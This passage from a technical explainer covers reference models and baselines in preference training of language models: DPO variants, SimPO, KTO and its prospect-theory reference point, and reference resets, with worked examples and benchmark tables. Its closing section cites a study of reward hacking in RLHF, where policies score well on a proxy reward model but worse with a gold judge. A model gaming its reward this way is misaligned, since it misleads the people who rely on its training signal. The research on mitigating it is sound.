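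Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this bias remains even with a perfect reward model, and that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same family does not remove it. They also found that real reference models are often far more lopsided than 30 to 70. When Llama-2-7B wrote two answers to a prompt, one was often many times as likely as the other, possibly because an answer's probability shrinks with every token. If the reference model favored $b$ by 99 to 1, a 60% majority for $a$ would raise the probability of $a$ only from 1% to 1.5% at $\beta = 1$.

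Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. In theory this reproduces the 60–40 split. In practice a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote unnatural text, since most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model had never learned to score them. Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference model back, but only for answers it gives a very low probability. On Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. These experiments used PPO, which has the same theoretical optimum as DPO.

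Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps the reference model's gap when it favors the preferred answer and replaces it with zero when it favors the rejected one. In the 60% example at $\beta = 1$, this would leave $a$ with 0.52 instead of 0.39. With otherwise identical settings, the policy gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 60.4% of held-out pairs under HyPO, compared with 55.9% under DPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO protects less against bad labels. If a rater chose the wrong answer and the reference model had the right order, HyPO pushes the policy toward the wrong answer harder than DPO does.

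### Choosing the reference model

Rafailov and colleagues recommended using the model that generated the dataset's answers as the reference model. If that model was unavailable, they first trained a model to imitate the preferred answers and used it instead. Either way, the policy and the reference model started out identical, and most later work kept this arrangement.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested different reference models and different values of $\beta$, which sets how strongly training keeps a model close to its reference. They scored models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, and corrected for GPT-4's preference for long answers. Two well-known recipes had set $\beta$ to 0.1, but the best value was 0.01 for Mistral 7B and 0.02 for Tulu 2 7B, a model built on Llama 2. But at 0.01, Tulu 2 scored 7.86, below the 8.50 it had before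 this training, and at 0.005 it degenerated.

They then tried two stronger models as references. The table gives the best score over all values of $\beta$:

| Model trained | Before DPO | Own copy as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

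Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference model helps only when it is similar to the model being trained. The table fits this, but four combinations are weak evidence. Imitation may explain part of the largest gain. With a stronger reference model, the factor on a pair stays high until the policy's gap reaches the reference model's, so DPO teaches the policy some of that model's preferences. Mistral 7B scored 20.25, just below its reference model's 20.55.

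Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, obtained a better reference model without outside help. They trained a model on the preference data, then started again from the original model and trained it on the same data, with the first result as a "guiding" reference. Pairs no longer start with equal weight. At $\beta = 0.05$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.73 if the first run raised the log-probability gap between its preferred and rejected responses by 20, and 0.27 if the gap fell by 20. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the model learned in the first.

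Scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 2.5 points on average across four models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordinary DPO reached 36.3 and the guided version 39.3. Two passes of ordinary DPO, which used as much computation as the guided version, reached only 35.2. Pan and colleagues also split a dataset in half to test whether the guide should be trained on the same pairs as the model it guides. On one half, a guide trained on those pairs raised the score from 11.6 to 13.9, and a guide trained on the other half raised it to 12.9. On the second half, neither guide made much difference.

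If both runs reached their theoretical optimum, a guide trained with DPO would add nothing. The first run multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta_1}$, and the second multiplies the result by $e^{r/\beta_2}$, up to normalization. A single run with $1/\beta = 1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2$ gives the same probabilities. In the 60% example, answer $a$ has a probability of 0.49 after either two runs at $\beta = 1$ or one run at $\beta = 0.5$. Pan and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each method and still saw a gain, so the benefit probably comes from the order in which the model learns the pairs.

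Cha and Cho's warning about distilled reference models also applies to DPO. If the rejected answer's probability has not changed, the factor at $\beta = 0.5$ is only about 0.01 for the answer that the policy had raised from one in a million to 1%, so learning almost stops while the answer is still rare. This explains why progress stalls but not why it never begins, because a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model has a factor of ½ on every pair.

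In the simulation, the broad reference model covered six of eight clusters of possible answers, while the distilled one covered only three or four. Distilling first led to worse results under both PPO and DPO with fresh samples. But each policy started as a copy of its reference model, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of a narrow reference model from that of a narrow starting point.

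### Training without a reference model

Removing $\rho$ from the DPO loss has the same effect as using a reference model that gives every answer equal probability. When Liu and colleagues did this with Mistral 7B, the policy's own probabilities ranked 69.7% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for the best DPO model. But the policy trained without $\rho$ scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.25 for the best DPO model, and its answers were twice as long. ORPO, which replaces the reference model with an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answers, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting.

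The imitation loss directly encourages the model to keep preferred answers probable, which the pairwise loss does not. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes another method of this kind, SLiC-HF, which combines imitation with a fixed target $\delta$. SLiC-HF widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers until the gap reaches $\delta$.

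A reference model also corrects for length. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability under both models, and most of that effect cancels in the ratio. Without the ratio, a 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.8 per token has a total of −160, while a 100-token answer averaging −0.9 has −90. The longer answer looks far less likely even though its typical token is more probable. SimPO, the best-known method without a reference model, therefore divides by length:

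$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a fixed margin that replaces the reference model's gap in DPO, so SimPO uses the same threshold for every pair, while DPO's varies from pair to pair. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.2$, values that Pan and colleagues used, the push falls to half strength once the preferred answer leads by 0.48 in average log-probability per token. At that point its typical token is about 1.6 times as probable as the rejected answer's.

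Two of the studies compared DPO with SimPO on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Study | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | Yuan and colleagues | 24.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | Yuan and colleagues | 40.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | Pan and colleagues | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Instruct | Pan and colleagues | 36.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | Pan and colleagues | 24.8 | 34.7 |
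| Qwen2.5 7B, Instruct | Pan and colleagues | 52.2 | 51.7 |

SimPO lost its lead only on the two Instruct models that Pan and colleagues trained on the models' own answers. Pan and colleagues suggest this may be because the preferred and rejected answers in those models' datasets were closer in length, which makes dividing by length matter less. They trained the other four models on a shared dataset with larger differences in length.

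*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs of each. ORPO scored highest at 53.89%, while plain DPO scored 49.76%. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. With only five runs each, however, such a strict test can easily miss a real difference of a few points.

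## Reference points from prospect theory

DPO and its variants learn from pairs of answers, but people who rate a chatbot often see one answer at a time and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from these separate ratings. Because it has no second answer for comparison, it uses a zero point borrowed from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses.

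### Gains and losses of money

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed prospect theory to explain why people's choices between gambles break the rules of expected utility, the standard economic model. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by the total wealth they end up with.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a formula to such judgments. With the reference point written as $z_0$, the value of an outcome $z$ is

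$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning a change matters less the farther it is from the reference point. The first \$100 of a gain adds 57.5 units of value and the second \$100 only 48.4. The factor of 2.25 produces loss aversion, so losing \$100 subtracts 129.5 units, over twice what gaining \$100 adds. The exponent and the factor are both medians from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions.

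The same outcome can be a gain from one reference point and a loss from another. Suppose two employees each receive a \$1,000 bonus. One expected nothing, so the bonus is a gain of \$1,000, worth +437 units. The other had counted on \$1,500, so the same bonus is a loss of \$500, worth −534.

The experiment tested the reference point directly. Students compared an even chance of losing \$20 or winning \$50 with an even chance of losing \$50 or winning some larger prize. To accept the extra \$30 of possible loss, the median student wanted the prize to be \$62 higher. Tversky and Kahneman then added \$70 to the fixed amounts, so that the possible losses of \$20 and \$50 became gains of \$50 and \$20. The worst outcome of the second gamble was still \$30 lower, but now the median student wanted the prize to be only \$29 higher.

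### From dollars to log-probabilities

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced dollars with DPO's implicit reward, but without the factor $\beta$, which KTO applies in a later step:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

KTO's reference point is the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model:

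$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

The power function in the 1992 formula makes training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues used the logistic function $\sigma$, which also flattens out in both directions. The value of an answer is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\hat r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is labeled desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \hat r)\big) & \text{if it is labeled undesirable} \end{cases}$$

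and training maximizes its average over the data. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of label counts, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens.

In the running example, suppose the policy has moved from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The implicit rewards are −0.92 for the wrong answer, +0.22 for the adequate one and +1.10 for the excellent one, and the reference point $z_0$ is 0.26. The adequate answer is more likely than it was under the reference model, but in prospect theory's terms it is a small loss because its reward is just below $z_0$.

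### The label sets the direction

If $z_0$ worked like the reference point in the bonus example, a small loss would count as bad and training would make the adequate answer less likely. The gradient rules this out. The slope of $\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, the reference model is frozen, and KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the update. One rated answer therefore moves the parameters in the direction

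$$\pm\,\lambda\,\beta\; s\,(1-s)\;\nabla\log\pi(y|x), \qquad s = \sigma\big(\beta(\hat r - z_0)\big)$$

with a plus sign for a desirable answer and a minus sign for an undesirable one. Everything else in front of the gradient is positive, whatever the value of $z_0$. A thumbs-up on the adequate answer pushes its probability up and a thumbs-down pushes it down, on either side of the reference point.

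The reference point affects only the factor $s(1-s)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when the implicit reward equals $z_0$. With $\beta = 0.1$ it takes these values:

| Answer | $z_0 = 0$ | $z_0 = 10$ | $z_0 = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, implicit reward 20 | 0.105 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Either label, implicit reward 0 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.045 |
| Undesirable, implicit reward −20 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.007 |

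Implicit rewards of this size are plausible for long answers, because a 300-token answer reaches 30 if each token's log-probability rises by 0.1. For a desirable answer whose probability has not changed, raising $z_0$ from 0 to 30 cuts the factor from 0.25 to about 0.045. The factors in the top and bottom rows change in opposite directions, so with a higher $z_0$, training continues to reinforce good answers that have already gained probability but does little to further suppress bad answers that have already lost it.

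Ethayarajh and colleagues give a different intuition. They argue that if the model raises a desirable answer's implicit reward "in a blunt manner", the KL divergence rises too and the model makes no progress, so it has to learn exactly what makes the answer desirable. The loss does stay flat in that case, but $z_0$ contributes nothing to the gradient, so no part of the update steers the model away from blunt changes. If $\hat r$ and $z_0$ both rise to 30, the factor stays at 0.25, its maximum, and the update keeps pushing the reward up just as strongly.

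Since the factor differs from answer to answer, $z_0$ can still affect where training ends. The answers share a fixed total probability, so an answer that training pushes up can lose probability to others that it pushes up more strongly.

DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit rewards rank badly wrong. KTO's weight shrinks when an answer's implicit reward is far above or below $z_0$, so a desirable answer far below it has little effect on training. This is useful if the answer was mislabeled, but it means KTO also learns little from good answers that are hard to fit. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may underfit complex data for this reason, and they suggest countering this with a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data.

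### Mismatched pairs

Computing $z_0$ as defined would require fresh answers from the policy, and generating them is slow. KTO instead reuses the answers in each small batch of $m$ examples but pairs every prompt with the answer to the next one (the last prompt gets the first answer):

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\rho(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right)$$

Each prompt's own answer would make a poor reference point because people often chose it as an example of good or bad writing, and its implicit reward is unusually high or low.

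The estimate is biased for several reasons. A KL divergence averages over answers that the policy would write to a given prompt, but the estimate uses answers to other prompts, such as a recipe paired with a question about taxes. Averaging over the wrong answers can even change the sign. In the running example, the average implicit reward is +0.26 over the policy's answers but −0.26 over the reference model's. The formula also replaces negative averages with 0, which makes the estimate less noisy but pushes it upward. If the average came out at +2 and −2 equally often, the mean after this step would be +1. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the mismatched average can also fall below the true divergence, because a policy may learn to avoid undesirable answers after any prompt. All the prompts in a batch also share one $\hat z_0$, although the policy may have changed a lot on some and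 hardly at all on others.

An error of this kind in a group average can make a good answer count as bad, but in KTO it can only give an answer too much or too little weight, so a crude estimate is tolerable. When the reference model has already been trained to imitate the desirable answers in the same dataset, the estimate soon falls close to zero, and the KTO paper suggests setting it to 0 to save computation.

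The paper also defends the bias on psychological grounds. People judging an answer cannot see everything the model might have written, so they probably rely on examples that come easily to mind, such as answers they have recently rated. That may be true, but nothing suggests that their errors resemble those from averaging over mismatched pairs.

### Training without the reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested each part of KTO on Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences, counting every preferred answer as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable. The table gives scores on GSM8K and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

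| Method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with $z_0 = 0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with $\log\sigma$ as the value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line as the value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Removing the reference point lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. It hardly changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (58.6 to 58.5), or HumanEval, a programming test (30.9 to 30.7). Every GSM8K score in the paper's ablation is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. If so, the GSM8K drop is a difference of eight questions, which could easily be chance.

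Even without $z_0$, KTO scored 9.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, so the reference point explains at most a small part of KTO's lead. The shape of the value function mattered more. Replacing the function with $\log\sigma$, which DPO also uses, lowered both scores to around DPO's level. With $\log\sigma$, the gradient no longer fades for desirable answers far below $z_0$ or undesirable ones far above it.

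A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so $z_0$ has no effect on the update. The update is then REINFORCE on stored answers with rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of 0 and no importance weights. The collapse on BBH may therefore have the same cause as the collapse Le Roux and colleagues saw with uncorrected REINFORCE.

### Loss aversion is switched off by default

In the 1992 formula, the factor of 2.25 applies to any outcome below the reference point. KTO's weights depend on the label instead, so a desirable answer gets $\lambda_D$ whether it is above or below $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this on the grounds that, by the end of training, all desirable answers should be above $z_0$ and all undesirable ones below it. They acknowledge that this doesn't hold earlier in training and leave a more faithful scheme to future work.

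Both weights are 1 by default, so KTO as normally run has no loss aversion. Explanations of the method often leave this unclear. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but gives equal weights as the default.

The experiments don't favor human-like loss aversion either. The setting in the paper's ablation closest to the students' median of 2.25 halves $\lambda_D$, which makes undesirable answers count twice as much as desirable ones. This lowered BBH from 52.6 to 30.5 and GSM8K from 53.5 to 47.0, though HumanEval rose slightly. Doubling $\lambda_D$ also lowered scores, to 45.3 on BBH and 43.0 on GSM8K. The paper recommends that, after correcting for the number of examples of each kind, desirable answers count 1 to 1.5 times as much as undesirable ones. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable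 one, that means setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 when $\lambda_U$ is 1. According to the paper, tasks such as preventing toxic output may instead need undesirable answers to count for more.

These weights do something that $z_0$ cannot. Suppose many people rate the same answer and a share $q$ of them approve. Both labels come with the same factor $s(1-s)$, so the direct push on the answer is proportional to

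$$\lambda_D\,q - \lambda_U\,(1-q)$$

With equal weights, training pushes an answer's probability up if more than half the raters approve of it. With $\lambda_U = 2.25$ and $\lambda_D = 1$, approval has to exceed 69%. If a thumbs-up is a reward of 1 and a thumbs-down a reward of 0, the weights act as a baseline of $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D + \lambda_U)$, which is 0.5 by default. When ratings conflict, this baseline separates good answers from bad ones, rather than the quantity KTO calls its reference point.

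Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when a prompt has only two possible answers and the weights are equal, every KTO update makes the majority's preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In the earlier example with 60% of raters on one side, DPO at $\beta = 1$ stopped with the majority's answer at 0.39. KTO would keep raising it toward 1, more and more slowly, until the other 40% almost never saw the answer they prefer. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this could make models, and perhaps their users' tastes, more uniform.

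### What preferences leave open

A person who prefers one answer to another may like both or dislike both. The KTO paper states this formally as a theorem. In the paper's latest version, the theorem assumes a logistic value function and a reference point that stays fixed when the rewards change. Under these assumptions, for any reward function there is another that gives the same optimal policy under a KL penalty and the same Bradley–Terry preferences but assigns different values to the answers.

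The proof adds a constant to every reward. In the running example with $\beta = 1$ and a reference point of 0.42, the values are 0.40 for the wrong answer, 0.59 for the adequate one and 0.64 for the excellent one. Adding 3 to every reward raises these values to 0.93, 0.97 and 0.97. People would still make the same choices between answers, but even the wrong answer now counts as a gain.

The result depends entirely on the assumption that the reference point stays fixed. If it also rose by 3, every value would stay the same. A person's expectations might well not change, but KTO's reference point is a function of the policy. Two reward functions with the same best policy have the same implicit rewards at that policy and the same $z_0$, so KTO assigns them identical values. KTO's formula therefore cannot supply the information that the theorem shows is missing from comparisons.

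Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. In 214 comparisons for each method, people preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. The explanation is doubtful because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels were derived from preference data. An answer was labeled desirable if the rater preferred it to the alternative, whether or not the rater liked it.

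### Whose expectations?

The reference point in the bonus example is in the employee's mind, whereas KTO computes its reference point by comparing two models' probabilities, which raters never see. When training begins, the policy and the reference model are the same, so every implicit reward is 0 and $z_0$ is 0. Every answer therefore starts exactly at the reference point, however much a rater liked or disliked it.

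The rater's expectations enter the training data through the label. Someone used to excellent answers may press thumbs-down on one that would please a newcomer. The label KTO receives therefore already reflects a comparison with that person's own reference point. If users come to expect more, they will press thumbs-down more often, but $z_0$ will change only when the policy changes.

A classifier that answers yes or no makes this especially clear. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) works out KTO for such a model, with a reference model that gives both answers a probability of 0.5. If the classifier says yes with probability $p$, then for that answer

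$$\hat r - z_0 = (1-p)\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The difference is 0.22 at $p = 0.9$. The formula has no term for a rater's expectation, and the paper calls KTO "a prospect-theoretic variant of logistic regression".

Later methods treat the reference point as a technical device. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to models that refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. Estimating a KL divergence takes too much computation for these models, so they replaced $z_0$ with the batch's average implicit reward. They chose this average to reduce noise and keep answers near the steep part of the logistic curve. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its original version in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another, as judged by a language model. They did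 not test the original $z_0$ for comparison, so the results show only that KTO can work without it. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the KL divergence as the reference point but applies KTO to feedback from running programs, where there may be no human judgment to model.

Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text, and they leave open which value functions and reference points would describe those judgments. Answering that would take experiments that raise or lower people's expectations before they rate text.

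### A broad family of losses

KTO belongs to a family that the paper calls human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss qualifies if it is an average of terms of the form

$$a\; v\big(\hat r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\hat r(x,Y')]\big)$$

plus a constant. The implicit reward may include a scale factor such as $\beta$, $Q$ is a distribution over answers whose average implicit reward serves as the reference point, and $v$ is any function that never decreases. The coefficient $a$ can be positive or negative.

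Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and PPO's clipped loss both qualify. In DPO, the reference point for the preferred answer is the rejected answer's implicit reward. For PPO, the proof mixes the current and previous policies in the proportion that makes the reference point always 0. The advantage, which is part of the coefficient $a$, then determines whether training favors or discourages an output. The baseline that separates good outputs from bad in PPO is therefore part of $a$, not the reference point in the prospect-theory sense.

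The definition requires neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion. The straight-line version of KTO that scored 6.1 on BBH is a HALO as well.

To see whether belonging to the HALO family matters, the researchers compared DPO and a version of PPO trained on stored answers with two methods outside the family. One, SLiC, combines a fixed target gap with imitation. The other trains the model to imitate good answers after one marker token and bad answers after another, then uses the "good" marker at deployment. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, the HALOs did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion upward. Because the four methods also differ in many other ways, the comparison cannot show that the resemblance to prospect theory caused the gap.

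### Adding distorted probabilities

KTO leaves out the second half of prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, giving too much weight to small ones and too little to large ones. With the median parameter for gains in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a 5% chance of a prize is weighted as if it were 13%, and a 90% chance as if it were 71%. The KTO paper set this aside because people never see a language model's full range of possible answers.

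*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with KTO, argues that training should sample each answer as often as people imagine the model producing it. It argues that fresh answers from the policy come closer to this than stored ones, which would help explain why on-policy training tends to work better. The paper also proves that PPO's clipping is a limiting case of sampling with distorted probabilities.

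Their method adds two steps to an existing loss such as DPO, KTO or GRPO. It regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, on the grounds that the standard for judging a policy changes as the policy does. It also limits each token's probability ratio between policy and reference model to the range from 0.22 to 4.48. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on fresh answers had produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on stored ones. These steps closed the gap for all three losses, as long as the original model already gave the stored answers fairly high probability.

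The results are useful in practice but are weak evidence for the psychological theory. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which does not depend on how people distort probabilities. The clipping limits represent that distortion, but Liu and colleagues chose the range that gave the best results instead of measuring how people perceive text. They assume that the curve for money has the same shape for language, but say this is not guaranteed.

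The method also helped on mathematics problems, where the reward depended on correctness and formatting. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about 59% of the test problems whether it received new answers at every step or only every 64 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the reasoning is in human language. A simpler explanation is that both changes keep the policy close to a recent reference model, which would make training on old answers more stable regardless of who or what grades them.

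## What happens when the baseline moves during training

Most baselines move during training. The average reward rises as the policy improves, a critic's predictions follow it, and some developers replace the reference model partway through. As a result, an answer that used to count as good may start to count as bad, and training may then make that answer less likely instead of more likely. The worry is that this changes the average update, so training ends at a different model from the one the grader was supposed to define.

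Each "if" is a separate claim, and which of them hold depends on the baseline.

### A rising average

In the running example, the adequate answer's advantage changes from positive to negative during training, although its reward stays at 0.8. The policy starts at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) with an average reward of 0.42, so the answer's advantage is +0.38. Once training has moved the policy to (0.05, 0.35, 0.60), the average reward is 0.88 and the answer's advantage is −0.08. In groups of four, a sampled adequate answer falls below the group average 6% of the time under the starting policy and 81% of the time under the later one.

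When every reward is 0 or 1, a moving baseline cannot change whether an answer counts as good or bad, because the average reward always lies between the two. A rising average only gives correct answers less weight and wrong answers more. Much of the training on checkable tasks therefore doesn't have this problem.

With graded rewards, moving the baseline can flip the sign of the update from a single draw without changing the average update. Suppose a developer had frozen the baseline at 0.42. Under the later policy, each draw of the adequate answer would then raise its score by $0.247\alpha$. But the policy now draws the excellent answer 60% of the time, and each of those draws would lower the adequate answer's score by $0.203\alpha$. Over all draws, the adequate answer's score would fall by $0.028\alpha$ on average, exactly as it does with a baseline of 0.88. The adequate answer loses probability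 because a better one has become common, and this would happen under any baseline that doesn't depend on which answer the policy drew.

The baseline can move without changing the goal because training maximizes the average reward, not the average advantage. When the baseline is the policy's exact average reward, the average advantage is zero for every policy, so maximizing it couldn't favor one policy over another. At each step, the optimizer treats the baseline as a constant, without accounting for how a parameter change would affect it. This leaves the gradient of the average reward, and the policy that maximizes that reward is the same throughout training.

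### Few samples and old answers

That argument is about averages, and it weakens when training uses only a few samples. Chung and colleagues showed with bandit problems that the sign of each multiplier can then determine which answer a run settles on. A baseline that follows the average reward is usually safer in this respect than a frozen one, because the updates toward an answer shrink as the policy becomes certain of that answer. A running average that updates slowly has some of the same risk as a frozen baseline while rewards are rising, because it lags behind them.

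Old answers are a bigger problem, because a change in the baseline then changes even the average update. The table gives the average push on each score when the policy has reached (0.05, 0.35, 0.60):

| Training answers | Baseline | Wrong | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Any | −0.044 | −0.028 | +0.072 |
| From the starting policy | 0.42 | −0.210 | +0.152 | +0.058 |
| From the starting policy | 0.88 | −0.417 | +0.129 | +0.288 |

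With old answers, raising the baseline from 0.42 to 0.88 makes the push on the excellent answer five times as large. Neither baseline pushes the adequate answer in the right direction. Arnal and colleagues proved that the baseline can also change where uncorrected training ends. A baseline that tracks the improving policy rises above the average reward of the old answers, and in that range the outcome depends on where the policy started. A group average avoids this problem because it comes from the same old answers as the rewards we compare it with.

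### Which moves change the final model

The other baselines give different combinations of replies:

| What moves | Can it flip the sign of a sample's weight? | Does the average update change? | Does the final model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, fresh answers | Only with graded rewards | No | No, given enough samples |
| Average reward, old answers | Only with graded rewards | Yes | It can |
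| Comparison answer, judge reports only the winner | Yes | Yes | It can |
| KTO's reference point | No | Yes | It can |
| Reference model in DPO | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reference model, KL penalty in the loss | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reference model, KL penalty in the reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two cases in the table show that sign flips are a poor guide to whether a moving baseline does the damage people worry about. When the average rises, some signs flip, but the goal stays the same. Replacing DPO's reference model does change the goal, even though the human label still decides which answer training pushes up and so no signs flip.

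Changing the comparison answer during training can prevent the policy from ever settling. In the earlier example of circular preferences, training against a stored concise answer produces a friendly policy. If the developer then stores a friendly answer, training produces a detailed policy, and if the developer next stores a detailed answer, training produces a concise policy again.

### Replacing the reference model

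A reference reset replaces the reference model with the current policy and continues training. In theory, the rounds combine in the same way as Pan and colleagues' two DPO runs. With $\rho$ as the original reference model and $\pi_1$ as the best policy from the first round, the best policy from the second is

$$\pi_2(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \rho(y|x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}$$

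After $i$ rounds the exponent is $ir/\beta$, which is the same as $r/(\beta/i)$. So $i$ rounds at strength $\beta$ end at the same policy as a single round at strength $\beta/i$ with the original reference model. In the running example with $\beta = 0.2$:

| Round | Bar (soft value) | Wrong | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
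| 2 | 0.90 | below 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.95 | below 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.99 | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The adequate answer's reward of 0.8 is above the bar in the first round and below it in the second, so its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.59 and then falls to 0.35. A single round at $\beta = 0.1$ would produce the same policy, with a bar of 0.81, the average of the two rounds' bars. After enough rounds, nearly all the probability goes to the excellent answer, as it would with no penalty.

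The derivation assumes that every round reaches its optimum. At the other extreme, a developer could reset the reference model to the current policy after every step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the contribution of GRPO's penalty to a token's weight as $\beta(\rho/\pi - 1)$, which is zero when the policy and reference model agree. They would agree at the start of every step, so the penalty would never affect an update. The strength of the anchor therefore depends on both $\beta$ and the interval between resets.

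### Do resets do more than a weaker penalty?

If the equivalence were the whole story, developers could skip the resets and lower $\beta$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on a task of summarizing Reddit posts. A "gold" reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for human raters. It labeled the pairs of summaries used to train a smaller reward model, and it later compared the finished policies' summaries with those in the dataset. Training used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and resets came every 200 steps. The table gives win rates in percent:

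| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the models and did nothing for the fourth. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter one without them.

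The researchers tuned $\beta$ separately for each method, so too strong a penalty alone does not explain why the fixed-reference runs did worse. For Pythia 1B, no value of $\beta$ let a fixed-reference run match the runs with resets. The equivalence predicts that a run with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ and a run without them at $\beta = 0.06$ should reach the same policy after five rounds. The two runs earned similar rewards from the reward model used in training, but the gold model scored the run with resets much higher.

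An even closer comparison kept the original reference model and lowered the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which gives every round the same theoretical optimum as resets would. This did better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than resets. Since the optimum is the same, the advantage of resets over this schedule must come from the path that training takes.

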